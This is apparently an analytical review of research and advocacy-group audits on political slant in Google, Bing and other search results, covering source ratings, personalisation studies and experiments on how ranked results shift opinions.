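| Google's ordinary links | 1.36 / – | – / 0.73 | 1.66 / 1.55 |
| Google's news box | – / – | – / 0.77 | 3.13 / 2.79 |
| Bing | 1.23 / 1.17 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 1.49 / 1.57 |

Searches for a Republican name consistently returned more right-leaning outlets, especially in Google's news box. Searches for a Democratic name had a weaker, less consistent effect on left-leaning outlets, perhaps because those outlets were already so common. Democratic queries never reduced the share of right-leaning outlets, and in the monthly searches they increased it in the news box, with an odds ratio of 1.33. The query's party changed the overall lean less than the table may suggest. In Bing's monthly results, left-leaning outlets made up an estimated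 61.2% of news sources for Democratic queries and 52.5% for Republican ones.

These figures describe a few famous people. Two of the three Republican queries contained Trump's name, so the "Republican" effect may largely be a Trump effect. Up to 20 browsers in each place ran the same query at the same moment. The statistical model allowed for differences between browsers but not for the similarity of results for the same query, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about Republican politicians in general. The researchers acknowledge that they used few queries.

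Location made very little difference. Left-leaning outlets were no more common in searches from Los Angeles than in searches from Dallas. Google's ordinary links were also fairly steady over time, but its news box was not. On 3 November, left-leaning outlets' share of the news box was 13.5 percentage points higher for Democratic queries than for Republican ones. The next day, it was 17.8 points lower for Democratic queries. Someone who checked the box on only one of those days could have reported a strong effect, with the direction depending on the day.

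News coverage made up a larger share of the results for Republican queries than for Democratic ones, by 14.1% in the monthly searches and 10.5% in the daily ones. Democratic queries returned more government pages, probably because Biden and Harris were in office. The press therefore had more influence over what people read about Trump and Vance, which researchers cannot detect by counting left and right outlets.

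The researchers see their results as partly in line with Republican complaints, but they point out that a left-leaning outlet doesn't necessarily praise Democrats. They did not read the articles. They also did not compare the results with the news available, so their audit can't show whether Google or Bing amplified the left.

### What the news supply contains and what ranking adds

Kulshrestha and colleagues measure how much lean a ranking adds by subtracting the lean of the available material from the lean of the ranked results. Outsiders can't see what material Google had to choose from, so the researchers compared only the final results of Google and Twitter.

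In *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) used Media Cloud, a database of news stories from outlets around the world, as a substitute. In March 2024, they took the most popular searches in Brazil, Britain and the United States from Google Trends, ran each one five times over 15 hours, and saved the 143,976 results that appeared in the News tab. They then looked for stories in Media Cloud that contained the same search terms.

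They took political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rate outlets that the website did not cover. This part of the study excludes Brazil because too few Brazilian outlets had ratings. The shares and averages below are calculated from the published counts. The shares leave out unrated outlets, and the averages use a scale from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right).

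| | Left | Centre | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Media Cloud | 48% | 35% | 17% | −0.33 |
| US, Google | 52% | 34% | 14% | −0.40 |
| UK, Media Cloud | 40% | 9% | 51% | 0.50 |
| UK, Google | 42% | 29% | 29% | 0.03 |

Hernandes and Corsi concluded that Google's results leaned slightly further left than the baseline in both countries. For the United States, about four-fifths of the lean would come from the supply of news (−0.33) and the rest from Google (−0.07).

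Even the −0.07 difference is doubtful, because 27% of Google's American results came from outlets with no rating, compared with 10% of the stories in Media Cloud. If all the unrated outlets were centrist, the average would be −0.29 for both Google and Media Cloud, and the difference would disappear. The British difference would still be about −0.42. But it arose mostly because Google showed right-leaning outlets less and centrist ones more than Media Cloud did, and Media Cloud's list of British national sources may include too few centrist outlets. Google also shows local, foreign and specialist sites that such a list would leave out.

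The figures also cover searches on every subject, and about half were about sport. For American political searches alone, about 64% of the rated results came from left-leaning outlets and 18% from right-leaning ones. Without a count of the political stories in Media Cloud, nobody can tell how much of that lean came from the mix of political stories available.

The order of the results is better evidence of a ranking effect. In the United States, right-leaning outlets tended to appear lower in the results than left-leaning outlets of similar popularity. Hernandes and Corsi measured popularity with Open PageRank, which imitates Google's own measure of how many other sites link to a site. Being one step further right on the political scale lowered an outlet's position about as much as having 0.23 fewer popularity points. The effect was modest, since the most frequently shown American outlets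 typically had 1.3 points more than the rest. The model explained only 3% of the variation in position. It also left out reliability, which could account for the effect if the right-leaning outlets were less reliable. In Britain, they found no significant effect.

After accounting for popularity, an outlet's leaning did not predict how often it appeared in Google's results, but how much it published did matter. Each additional story on a topic in Media Cloud raised the outlet's odds of appearing in Google's results for that topic by about 10%. This would favour large newsrooms whatever their politics, and in the United States raters place many of the largest on the left.

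Popularity isn't an entirely independent explanation, however, because Google sends readers to the sites it ranks highly, which can make them even more popular. Hernandes and Corsi suspect such a feedback loop but say that proving it would take long-term evidence.

### The Media Research Center's counts

The Media Research Center is a conservative advocacy group whose stated mission is to combat "falsehoods and censorship" by the news media and Big Tech (Pariseau, 2026, *Google Tries, Fails to Rebut MRC Special Report*). Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories* reports that L. Brent Bozell III founded it in 1987 to document liberal media bias, and that the Republican donor Robert Mercer has given it at least $20.4 million since 2008.

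After the 2026 midterms, the Center counted 247 stories from left-leaning outlets and 29 from right-leaning ones in searches for 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats. The headline on Ruiz's article about the count refers to searches for Republican lawmakers, but the total covers both parties. The count was 120 to 23 for the Republicans and 127 to 6 for the Democrats.

The Center argues that Google tells publishers it aims to "expose users to diverse perspectives" but does the opposite. No Republican in the test had more than two stories from right-leaning outlets, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had none, compared with six from left-leaning outlets. David Bozell, the Center's president, said that Google owes the public an explanation.

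The Center also counts the top stories on Google News, a separate service that shows headlines without a search. The Center's staff recorded the top 20 stories at about 8:30 each morning in February 2026 and found 314 from left-leaning outlets and 11 from right-leaning ones, according to NewsBusters' *314-11*. NewsBusters' *Google News Pushes Election Doom as Trump Allies, UK Reform Score Wins* reports 393 from the left, 141 from the centre and 10 from the right for May.

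**Sampling.** The February and May counts each cover hundreds of stories, enough to establish that the morning list leaned left by AllSides' ratings. Some of the Center's other tests are much smaller. The Media Research Center (2025) based one on only three searches, "DC crime", "DNI Tulsi Gabbard" and "Trump Russia Ukraine", and left out any site that AllSides had not rated. The count of lawmakers' results used more searches but covers a single period after an election. Because the news box changed so much from day to day in 2024, the searches would be worth repeating at other times.

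Google's main public reply concerns sampling. In July 2026, the Center reported that Google News and Apple News had kept stories critical of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, out of their top 20 morning stories since the previous November. A Google spokesperson told Straight Arrow News that the claims were "totally false" and that the Center had checked only once a day, from a single account. Google News updates all day and adjusts its stories to each user's interests and location. Dan Schneider, a vice-president of the Center, compared the method to a blood test for iron, which a patient might take once a week, and said that checking at other times of day had made no meaningful difference.

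Schneider's comparison works for average slant. If the morning list leans heavily left on nearly every day of a month, the afternoon list probably does too, unless Google chooses stories differently later in the day. But it can't show that particular stories never appeared, because a story could reach the top 20 at noon and be gone by the next morning. Straight Arrow News adds that the Center had no evidence that Google reviewed and rejected any of the stories. A national list of 20 headlines may also have little room for a Michigan primary, so the Center would need to show that critical stories about comparable Republicans made the list.

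AllSides has five categories, and the Center combines "left" with "lean left". In another count, NewsBusters reports all five separately. Of 524 stories, 56 came from outlets rated left, 293 from lean left, 161 from centre, 4 from lean right and 10 from right. Combining the categories on each side gives a left-to-right ratio of 25 to 1, while counting only outlets rated fully "left" or "right" gives about 6 to 1. On a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right), the average story scores −0.73, a little to the right of "lean left". The results still clearly lean left, but most of that lean comes from outlets that AllSides considers only mildly partisan.

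The choice of rating scale can also predetermine the result. In its 2018 study, PJ Media reported that 96% of Google's news results for "Trump" came from left-wing outlets. PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, pointed out that the chart PJ Media used to rate outlets put ABC, NBC, CBS, CNN, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Politico and USA Today on the left. With nearly all the large newsrooms rated as left-wing, almost any list of widely read stories would have leaned left. PolitiFact disclosed that the same chart placed it left of centre, a label it rejects.

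Metaxa and colleagues judged whether a site was centrist by who shared its articles, while AllSides rates the outlet itself. A newspaper that both liberals and conservatives shared could therefore count as centrist in one study and left-leaning in another. This may explain part of the disagreement between the Center and the Stanford team.

The Center published comparisons of left and right outlets, but no count of the stories available to Google. The Media Cloud figures from 2024 give a rough idea of what such a count might show. The percentages below leave out centrist and unrated outlets.

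| Stories | Ratings mainly from | Share from the left |
|---|---|---|
| Media Cloud, US, all subjects, 2024 | Media Bias/Fact Check | 73% |
| Google's News tab, US, all subjects, 2024 | Media Bias/Fact Check | 79% |
| Google's News tab, Republican lawmakers, 2026 | AllSides | 84% |
| Google's News tab, Democratic lawmakers, 2026 | AllSides | 95% |
| Google News top stories, February 2026 | AllSides | 97% |
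| Google News top stories, May 2026 | AllSides | 98% |

An even split is the wrong baseline for judging amplification, since nearly three-quarters of the stories in the Media Cloud sample came from left-leaning outlets. But the supply of stories would have to be extremely lopsided to account for a left-leaning share of 97% or 98%. Different ratings, subjects and years could explain some of the gap, and a list of only 20 top stories favours the biggest outlets more than a long page of search results does. Even so, the Center's case looks stronger for Google News than for Google Search, and Google has not published the figures needed to test it.

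AllSides has reached similar results in its own audits. In 2018 its chief executive, John Gable, attributed the lean to the fact that most online news, and most of the news people read online, came from a left perspective, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Google News results favor left-leaning media, report finds* (2018). In 2025, AllSides found that 73% of Google News' top articles came from left-leaning outlets and 1% from right-leaning ones, and Straight Arrow News reports that the left's share had risen every year since 2022. Gable's explanation would account for that rise only if the supply of news or readers' habits had also moved left, or if AllSides had changed its ratings of major outlets. Google also disputed AllSides' conclusions, according to the Dallas Express.

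### Reliability and political leaning

Google's broader defence is that it rewards trustworthy sources. According to The Economist, its 10,000 human evaluators assess expertise and trustworthiness but not ideology. The researchers who audited search results for the 2024 election suggest that favouring trustworthy sources could produce a political gap even if no ranking rule considers politics. Prominent right-leaning outlets were involved in several controversies over their coverage of the 2020 election, and search engines may have ranked them lower because they seemed less reliable.

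Suppose, for example, that 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning outlets each publish one story, and that raters judge 48 of the left-leaning outlets and 16 of the right-leaning ones reliable. A search engine that showed every story from the outlets rated reliable, regardless of their political slant, would return results that were 75% left-leaning, compared with 60% of all the stories published. By the subtraction method, its ranking would have added 15 percentage points.

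Whether those 15 points count as political bias depends largely on whether the raters were right. If they were, the search engine gave most people what they want from a news search, and showing more of the other outlets would make the results less accurate. But if the raters had wrongly failed 12 conservative outlets, a correct list would have been only 63% left-leaning. Most of the shift would then have come from the raters' mistakes, and conservative publishers would have lost readers unfairly even though nobody at Google had considered their politics.

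Researchers can't easily rule this out with the ratings they use. Media Bias/Fact Check, for instance, judges both an outlet's leaning and its accuracy. If its staff were harsher on conservative outlets, they could make those outlets look both more extreme and less accurate, which would create part of the correlation between the two. The Economist found that poor trust scores also hurt a far-left site, which suggests that reputation matters on both sides, but one site is too little evidence to tell whether the standard is equally strict.

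It is also uncertain how much Google rewards reliability itself. On the 0-to-1 credibility scale that Hernandes and Corsi used, the typical score was 0.83 for the most frequently shown American outlets and 0.71 for the rest. But once they accounted for popularity, outlets with higher credibility appeared less often. In Britain, the Daily Mail was the second most frequently shown outlet with a score of 0.38, ahead of The Guardian at 0.75. Google may therefore favour reliable outlets largely because they tend to be popular. If so, the accuracy of the raters matters less than both Google's defenders and its critics suppose.

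To separate these explanations, researchers could compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that are equally popular, cover a topic equally heavily and have the same reliability score, then repeat the comparison using scores from conservative raters and from liberal raters separately. If right-leaning outlets still ranked lower when conservatives had judged them equally reliable, it would be hard to attribute the gap to the raters' bias. The Economist's test comes closest to this, but it covers only 2018 and uses a single set of reputation measures.

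Some critics would object to the lean even if every rating were accurate, because they think a search engine should show a range of views. The 2024 audit leaves open whether Google should reflect the media as it is or expose readers to different opinions. An audit can measure how far the results are from either goal, but it can't show which one Google should pursue.

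## What real users were shown and what they clicked

The audits of news outlets mostly used browsers with no search history, so they can't show whether Google gives Republicans and Democrats different results. To find out, researchers have collected results pages from real people and built artificial users with months of partisan habits. They were looking for a "filter bubble", a loop in which a system learns what someone believes and shows them more of it. They found much less of this on Google than many people feared, although results vary between cities.

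### Scoring websites by who shares them

Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, scored websites by their audience, so nobody had to judge an outlet's politics. They used a large panel of Twitter accounts whose owners appear in US voter registration records. For each website, they compared the proportion of registered Republicans who had shared a link to it (r) with the proportion of registered Democrats (d):

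score = (r − d) / (r + d)

This is the cue score γ, calculated from links instead of phrases. A site that only Democrats shared scores −1, and one that only Republicans shared scores 1. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) gives the scores of some well-known outlets. The last column is calculated from those scores.

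| Outlet | Score | Who was likelier to share it |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC | −0.62 | Democrats, by 4.3 times |
| New York Times | −0.26 | Democrats, by 1.7 times |
| Fox News | 0.61 | Republicans, by 4.1 times |
| Breitbart | 0.74 | Republicans, by 6.8 times |

A score of 0 means that equal proportions of each party's voters shared a site, not that the site is neutral. Some people also share articles to attack them. But the scores correlate at 0.96 with a similar set based on Facebook, so they don't seem to be specific to Twitter.

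Coverage is a bigger problem. Robertson and colleagues dropped every site with fewer than 50 shares, and only 2,584 of the 11,902 news sites in their later work had a score. The 78% without a score probably include many small local outlets.

### One search in two windows

In early 2017, Robertson and colleagues ran each search in a normal window and an incognito one on the computers of 187 volunteers. They compared the two lists of links using rank-biased overlap (RBO), which checks how many links the lists share in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the top places more weight. They defined personalisation as whatever the lists did not share:

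personalisation = 1 − RBO

Scores range from 0 for identical pages to 1 for pages with nothing in common. With the researchers' weights, swapping the first two links on a page would give a score of 0.062, while swapping the ninth and tenth would give 0.004.

Robertson and colleagues describe the personalisation they found as relatively low. Overall, it did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. It was 19.3% higher for people who had logged in to a Google account, and 37.6% higher on 20 January than on 17 February, perhaps because news about the inauguration was changing quickly.

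Volunteers with only a slightly positive or slightly negative opinion of Trump received the most personalised pages. This interested the researchers because earlier experiments had found such people the easiest to influence. But with 187 volunteers spread over an 11-point scale, the result may depend on a few people. The tests also seem to have treated every pair of pages as independent evidence, although one person could supply 105 pairs.

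The comparison would have missed any adjustment Google made for the person's city, because both windows used the same internet connection and it would have affected both pages. But random variation between two searches counted as personalisation, because the researchers had no second incognito window to measure that variation.

Robertson and colleagues applied their audience scores to the pages and found little evidence of a filter bubble. They also found that links near the bottom of the page leaned further left than links near the top. Google's ordering therefore moved the average page to the right, as measured by a rank-weighted average, which gives the top links more weight. Kulshrestha and colleagues used a similar average for Twitter.

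This is some evidence against the claim that Google pushes left-leaning outlets to the top, but it covers only the order of the links on the page, not which outlets Google left off.

The lean also varied with the query and the type of page element, and different elements drew on different sites. Among ordinary links, Wikipedia was the most common site at 8.7%, followed by the New York Times at 4.2%. In the row of news cards, the New York Times had 6.5%, CNN 6.4% and Fox News 3.7%. In a second kind of news box, which grouped stories in threes, the New York Times had 10.5% and Fox News 3.2%. News cards and knowledge boxes together took the first position 64.8% of the time, so an audit limited to ordinary links would usually have missed the first item on the page.

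### Shown, followed and visited

The researchers chose the starting queries for the 2017 searches. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) instead recorded people's everyday searches around the 2018 and 2020 elections for a larger study in *Nature*, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed*. They collected 102,114 sets of results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020, according to Northeastern University, where several of the researchers worked.

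The researchers measured three things for each person. "Exposure" is the news sites on the results pages that appeared on the person's screen. "Follows" are the sites the person visited from those pages, usually within a minute. "Engagement" is all the news sites the person visited, by any route.

Comparing the results users were shown with the results they clicked can separate Google's selection from the user's. For example, a Democrat and a Republican might both see a page with one link to the New York Times and one to Fox News. If the Democrat clicks the first link and the Republican clicks the second, the whole difference in what they read comes from their own choices, because Google showed them the same results.

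The table gives the gap in average audience score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats. The figures come from the 2022 preprint, which had slightly more participants than the published version.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (what Google showed) | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows (what they clicked) | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Engagement (everything they visited) | 0.206 | 0.134 |

If someone read only the New York Times and Fox News, moving 24% of their visits from one to the other would change their average by 0.206, which is the largest gap in the table. Moving 4% would change it by 0.037, the smallest gap.

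Robertson and colleagues then adjusted for age, education, interest in news and the words people had searched for, and most of the differences in exposure disappeared. Strong Republicans still followed links to sites further right than the ones independents followed, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020, while strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents. People aged 65 and over saw more right-leaning news than people under 25 in both elections, and in 2020 that difference remained after adjusting for queries.

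Unreliable news followed a similar pattern. In both elections, strong Republicans visited more unreliable news sites than independents did, but after the adjustments Google had not shown them more. The researchers counted a site as unreliable if it had a low score from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, or appeared on an earlier academic list of misleading sites. Such sites appeared on about 2% of the results pages that the average participant saw in 2018, and on fewer than 1% in 2020. In 2020, about 7% of participants made 90% of all the clicks from Google to unreliable sites.

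*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), another study of real browsing, also found that search brings people of different politics to the same news sites. It measured how varied each site's visitors were, using the variance of their positions on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. The average variance was 2.92 for visits that did not come through Google and 3.59 for visits that did. Google may not have caused all of this difference. People probably go straight to their favourite outlets and use Google for subjects they don't normally follow, which would make the audience more mixed however Google ranked the results.

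### Why the Nature study does not clear the algorithm

Robertson and colleagues concluded that people read partisan news more because of their own choices than because of what Google selects for them. They have good evidence that this explains why Republicans and Democrats read different things, but it doesn't address the complaint from conservatives that Google leans left for everyone. If Google replaced every link to Fox News with a link to the New York Times, the gap between what Republicans and Democrats are shown would probably shrink, and Google would look even fairer by the study's measure.

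Adjusting for queries also hides part of Google's influence on the results. When someone searches for "gun rights" and gets conservative websites, the user chose the words, but Google's systems determined how closely the politics of the results followed them. A search engine could return the same mix of outlets for "gun rights" and "gun violence", or two completely different mixes, and the adjustment would attribute any difference to the query. Autocomplete may also have suggested some of the words.

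The adjustment was also fairly rough. Robertson and colleagues used a statistical method that finds which words tend to occur together, then summarised everything a person had typed as nine average scores. This is reasonable for hundreds of thousands of private searches, but it doesn't compare two people who typed the same query, which is the only way to show whether Google treats them differently.

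Because the study scored whole websites, it would record no difference if Google showed Republicans the conservative columnists at the New York Times and showed Democrats the liberal ones. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, saved only the first page of results and did not collect data from incognito windows.

The researchers do not present the study as an acquittal. They note that Google did show some participants highly partisan and unreliable news. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the co-authors, said that the findings don't "let platforms like Google off the hook", according to Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*

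### 150 artificial users

Giving different people the same query requires a more controlled experiment. In *Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election*, Matter and Hodler (2025) created 150 artificial users in 25 American cities, with two in each city who had Democratic habits, two who had Republican habits and two who had no partisan habits. The software simulating these users ran from October 2020 to February 2021, a period that included the election, the Capitol riot and Trump's second impeachment.

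Matter and Hodler chose the partisan users' browsing and search habits with methods that Gentzkow and Shapiro had used for newspapers. They analysed more than 140 million partisan tweets to find the 100 websites most typical of each party's supporters, and assigned ten to each partisan user. They took partisan search terms from the speeches and tweets of members of Congress, keeping only those that the public also typed into Google. As a check, they compared states and found that Republican terms were more popular where Republicans won more votes (a correlation of 0.49).

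Every day, the partisan users visited a few of their favourite sites and ran several partisan searches. Then all 150 entered the same election queries, such as "illegal ballots" and "electoral vote". Because these queries were identical, their wording could not explain differences between the results pages.

Results varied a good deal between users, even when they entered the same query on the same day. In an earlier version of the study, *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2021), two such users' result pages had an average Jaccard index of 0.58 (the number of websites on both pages divided by the number on either). If each page listed eight websites, about six would appear on both. Google also gave more space to websites that a user had visited before, even though none of the users had logged in to an account.

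A user's party made little difference to the political lean of the results. The favourite sites that Google promoted were mostly popular and fairly centrist, while highly partisan favourites hardly ever reached the first page. The user's city mattered more. Users in Democratic cities saw more left-leaning results than users in Republican cities, whatever their own habits, mainly because Google showed users local websites.

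So the stronger personalisation in this study is compatible with the weak filter bubble in Robertson's. The studies could detect different things:

| | 2018 audit | Nature study | Artificial users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searched | 187 volunteers | 275 and 418 volunteers | 150 programmed profiles |
| Queries | Same for everyone | People's own | Same for everyone |
| Main comparison | Two windows on one computer | Strong Republicans and strong Democrats | Profiles with different habits and cities |
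| Effect of the user's city | Cancels out | Mixed in with other differences | Measured separately |

The timing also differed, and Matter and Hodler suggest that they may have found more personalisation because the contested election produced so much news from across the political spectrum, which gave Google more pages to choose from. Their profiles may have understated some effects, since the 2018 audit found more personalisation for people who had logged in. The profiles also always clicked the first link, which no real person does.

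The difference between cities may partly reflect how newspapers are scored. A newspaper in a Democratic city has mostly Democratic readers, so it will tend to score as left-leaning on any scale based on who shares its articles, even if its reporting is neutral. Matter and Hodler reduced this problem by averaging five sets of ratings, some of which used the text of articles or people's judgments instead of sharing. The results varied between the sets but showed the same general pattern. Some of the difference is probably real, since Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers in Republican areas used more Republican language. If so, Google's results reflect a difference that already exists between local newspapers.

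The audit of Google and Bing before the 2024 election found no such effect when it compared Los Angeles with Dallas. But the city of Dallas votes Democratic, so the comparison was a poor test of whether Republican places get different results.

### Whether slanted rankings change minds

None of these studies measured whether the results affected anyone's opinions. The best-known evidence that search results could do so comes from Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, and Ronald Robertson, who later led the 2018 and 2023 studies. In 2015 they reported that slanted rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters, by as much as 80% in some demographic groups, and called this the search engine manipulation effect.

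In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) closely replicated the experiments with topics other than elections. They recruited 1,137 Americans online who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. Each person read short summaries of both sides, gave an opinion, and then had up to 15 minutes to use Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real web pages, six to a screen.

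Each group was shown the same pages in a different order. One group's list ran from the page most in favour to the page most against, and a second group's list ran the opposite way. The control group's list alternated between the two sides.

Epstein and Li report the result as "manipulation power":

manipulation power = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the number of supporters, meaning people who chose the view their list favoured, rose by 25.0%, from 124 to 155. The increases were 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay.

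These percentages are easy to misread. Among the 246 people in the AI experiment's two slanted groups, support for the favoured view rose from 50% to 63%, a gain of 13 percentage points. Manipulation power also depends heavily on how many people held the favoured view at the start. If the same 31 people had changed their minds in a group that began with 62 supporters, the figure would have been 50%. This may be one reason some demographic groups have such high figures.

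The effect has held up in repeated experiments. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, ran three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries and found that voting preferences shifted by 39.0%. If half the participants had initially preferred the candidate the results favoured, about 70% would have preferred that candidate afterwards. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) reported that seeing similarly biased content several times can produce increasingly large shifts. If so, experiments with a single search could understate the effect of months of slanted results.

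Epstein and Li also argue that search differs from other forms of political persuasion because opponents can't counter it. A campaign can respond to a hostile television advertisement with one of its own, but it has no equivalent response to slanted search results, since Google handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China. Many users don't notice a slant, and noticing may not protect them. In one of the 2015 experiments, with more than 2,000 people, the 8.6% who spotted the bias shifted further than the rest. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who noticed the slant may have read more of the results.

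### From Kadoodle to Google

The experiments show that an extreme ordering of results can have a large effect. A person in one of the slanted groups who looked only at the first screen saw six pages on the same side. None of the audits found Google sorting its results like that. In the Nature study, strong Republicans and strong Democrats saw pages whose average scores differed by at most 0.062 on a scale 2 points wide. Searches for politicians mostly return their own websites and profiles. A mild slant would presumably have a smaller effect, but these experiments don't show how much smaller. Testing several degrees of slant, including one copied from real Google pages, would help measure the difference.

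The setting was artificial in other ways. *News media impact on sociopolitical attitudes* cites a general complaint that psychologists often test media effects with material made up in a laboratory. Kadoodle partly avoids this problem by using real pages, but its users couldn't go back to their favourite outlets or argue with friends, and they saw no competing campaign. They gave their opinions immediately before and after searching, so the experiments can't show how long the change lasted. In the AI experiment, 38% of the people in the slanted groups noticed the bias, and some of them may have guessed what the researchers expected.

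The researchers also screened out people with strong opinions, whereas the clearest differences in the Nature study came from strong partisans, who already preferred outlets that matched their views. Rankings are therefore most likely to influence the people the exposure studies describe least well. Undecided voters can settle a close election, but only some of them will search for the candidates, and even fewer will see a one-sided page of results.

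Search suggestions influence people less directly than search results do, because a suggestion first has to change what somebody searches for. Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, report that negative suggestions draw far more clicks than neutral ones. Someone who wanted to help a candidate could therefore suppress negative suggestions about that candidate and leave those about the opponent in place. Epstein speculated that carefully chosen suggestions could shift people's searches and, through them, their opinions.

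The size of such an effect depends on every step between the suggestion and the vote. If a negative suggestion sent an extra 20% of undecided voters to a one-sided results page, and the page moved opinion by 13 percentage points, as in the AI experiment, the shift among all undecided voters would be 2.6 points. If undecided voters made up a tenth of the electorate, the overall shift would be about a quarter of a point. That could decide a very close race, but it is far smaller than the percentages from the experiments.

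Epstein now collects data from real voters. In *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony in Texas, Epstein (2024) said that a monitoring system was saving what Google and other companies sent to more than 14,500 registered voters in all 50 states, and that it had preserved more than 90 million items. A panel of that size could improve on the Nature study's sample of a few hundred. But outsiders would need to see the queries, the source ratings and the baseline to verify Epstein's claim that the results favour the left. Even then, the panel would show what voters saw but not whether it changed their votes. To test that, researchers could ask volunteers to install a browser extension that randomly reorders their real Google results for several weeks before an election, and survey them before and after.

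## Which parties and issues the results mention

Damião and colleagues counted the parties and issues mentioned in search results, rather than rating outlets, before the European Parliament election in June 2024 and the US presidential election that November. They concluded that Google strongly favoured topics that matter more to Republican voters, and that all four search engines they tested gave Europe's radical right too much prominence. The American finding and the seemingly opposite one from audits of news outlets can both be correct.

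### Scoring a topic by whose voters care about it

To decide which party an issue belongs to, Damião and colleagues used surveys of American voters. An issue's leaning, L, is the share of Republican voters who consider it important (R) minus the share of Democratic voters who do (D):

L = R − D

One of their two surveys was Pew Research Center's *Issues and the 2024 election* (2024). In it, 93% of Trump's supporters and 68% of Harris's said the economy was very important to their vote, a leaning of 25 points. Immigration scores 43 (82% against 39%) and abortion −32 (35% against 67%). The researchers averaged such figures with those from a YouGov survey that let people pick only one issue, then sorted the issues into five classes:

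- **Much more important to Republicans:** immigration
- **Slightly more important to Republicans:** the economy, foreign policy, taxes and government spending, violent crime
- **Neutral:** gun policy, education and a few others
- **Slightly more important to Democrats:** abortion, health care, climate change, racial inequality
- **Much more important to Democrats:** civil rights

With this mapping, nobody has to judge whether an article or its publisher is conservative. It also avoids a weakness of phrase dictionaries, which can count an article's subject as slant, because the researchers intend to measure the subject. They reason that attention to an issue can affect votes whatever an article says about it. Gallup's *Economy Most Important Issue to 2024 Presidential Vote* (2024) gives some support for this, since voters thought Trump would handle the economy better than Harris by 54% to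 45%. A person who had just read a neutral article about prices might therefore have moved slightly towards Trump.

The language model GPT-4o identified the parties, politicians and issues in each headline and web address. People then checked every distinct result for Europe and random samples of 100 for the United States. They found no wrong issues in the final sample, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

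A headline with an accurate topic label can still count toward the wrong party. The researchers told the model to include vote fraud under "civil rights", so an article about Republican claims of a stolen election would count as covering a Democratic topic.

### The economy in Google's American results

On 1 November 2024, four days before the election, automated browsers searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from 15 American counties, eight Democratic-leaning and seven Republican-leaning. They saved 2,903 first pages of results for 12 queries, none of which named a party or candidate. Some queries were general, such as "who should I vote for US elections 2024" and "most important issues US elections 2024". Six named a topic, such as "US election candidates abortion".

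Republicans got 51% of the party mentions in Google's results and Democrats got 49%, with no notable difference between counties. Damião and colleagues report that the Republican share was 3.6 points higher than in state polls. But the two parties' poll shares add up to only about 96%, because some voters were undecided or preferred other candidates, so at least one party had to look over-represented.

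Issues were mentioned much less evenly. The table gives each class's share of all issue mentions, calculated from the published figures and rounded. The last column covers 18,368 election stories from popular news sites in the two months before the vote.

| More important to | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | Yahoo | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, much | 5% | 9% | 21% | 17% | 8% |
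| Republicans, slightly | 83% | 29% | 29% | 28% | 52% |
| Neither | 0% | 12% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Democrats, slightly | 5% | 44% | 35% | 38% | 13% |
| Democrats, much | 7% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 23% |

The study's headline figure, that 83% of Google's issue results concerned topics more important to Republicans, covers only the "slightly" class. Adding immigration brings the total to 88%. The economy made up 52% of Google's issue mentions, and without it the "slightly" class's share falls to 62%. Immigration, the most Republican issue, was rarer on Google than on any of the other engines, which would be unlikely if Google were promoting Republican themes.

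The economy is also an odd topic to assign to one party. It was the top issue for voters as a whole, and Gallup found that 98% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important. The study's method counts the title of Gallup's report, "Economy Most Important Issue to 2024 Presidential Vote", as a Republican-leaning result, even though it is a neutral answer to one of the study's queries.

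Damião and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by comparing the results with how much voters cared about each issue. Google exceeded that baseline by 47 points for the "slightly Republican" class. However, a headline usually has room for one or two issues, while a survey asks about many. If ten articles reported the same poll, in which the economy narrowly beat health care, and each headline named only the top issue, the economy would get 100% of the mentions. Google could therefore exceed the baseline just by returning accurate articles about voters' priorities. This doesn't explain the remaining 62%, which came mostly from foreign policy and taxes.

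Damião and colleagues describe the other three engines as relatively balanced, which is true if balance means an even split. Compared with the news, however, these engines leaned towards Democratic topics. About 60% of issue mentions in news stories concerned topics more important to Republicans, compared with 88% on Google and 38% on Bing. If news coverage is the only baseline, Bing favoured Democratic topics by 22 points, nearly as much as the 28 points by which Google favoured Republican ones.

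The results also depend on very few searches. Racial inequality is not on any engine's list of issues, even though one of the queries was "US election candidates racism". The issue count therefore probably used only the general queries, and only two of those were about the most important issues. Gun policy and climate change have the same share on Bing (12.3%), on DuckDuckGo (12.6%) and on Yahoo (13.6%), most likely because one headline that mentioned both appeared repeatedly.

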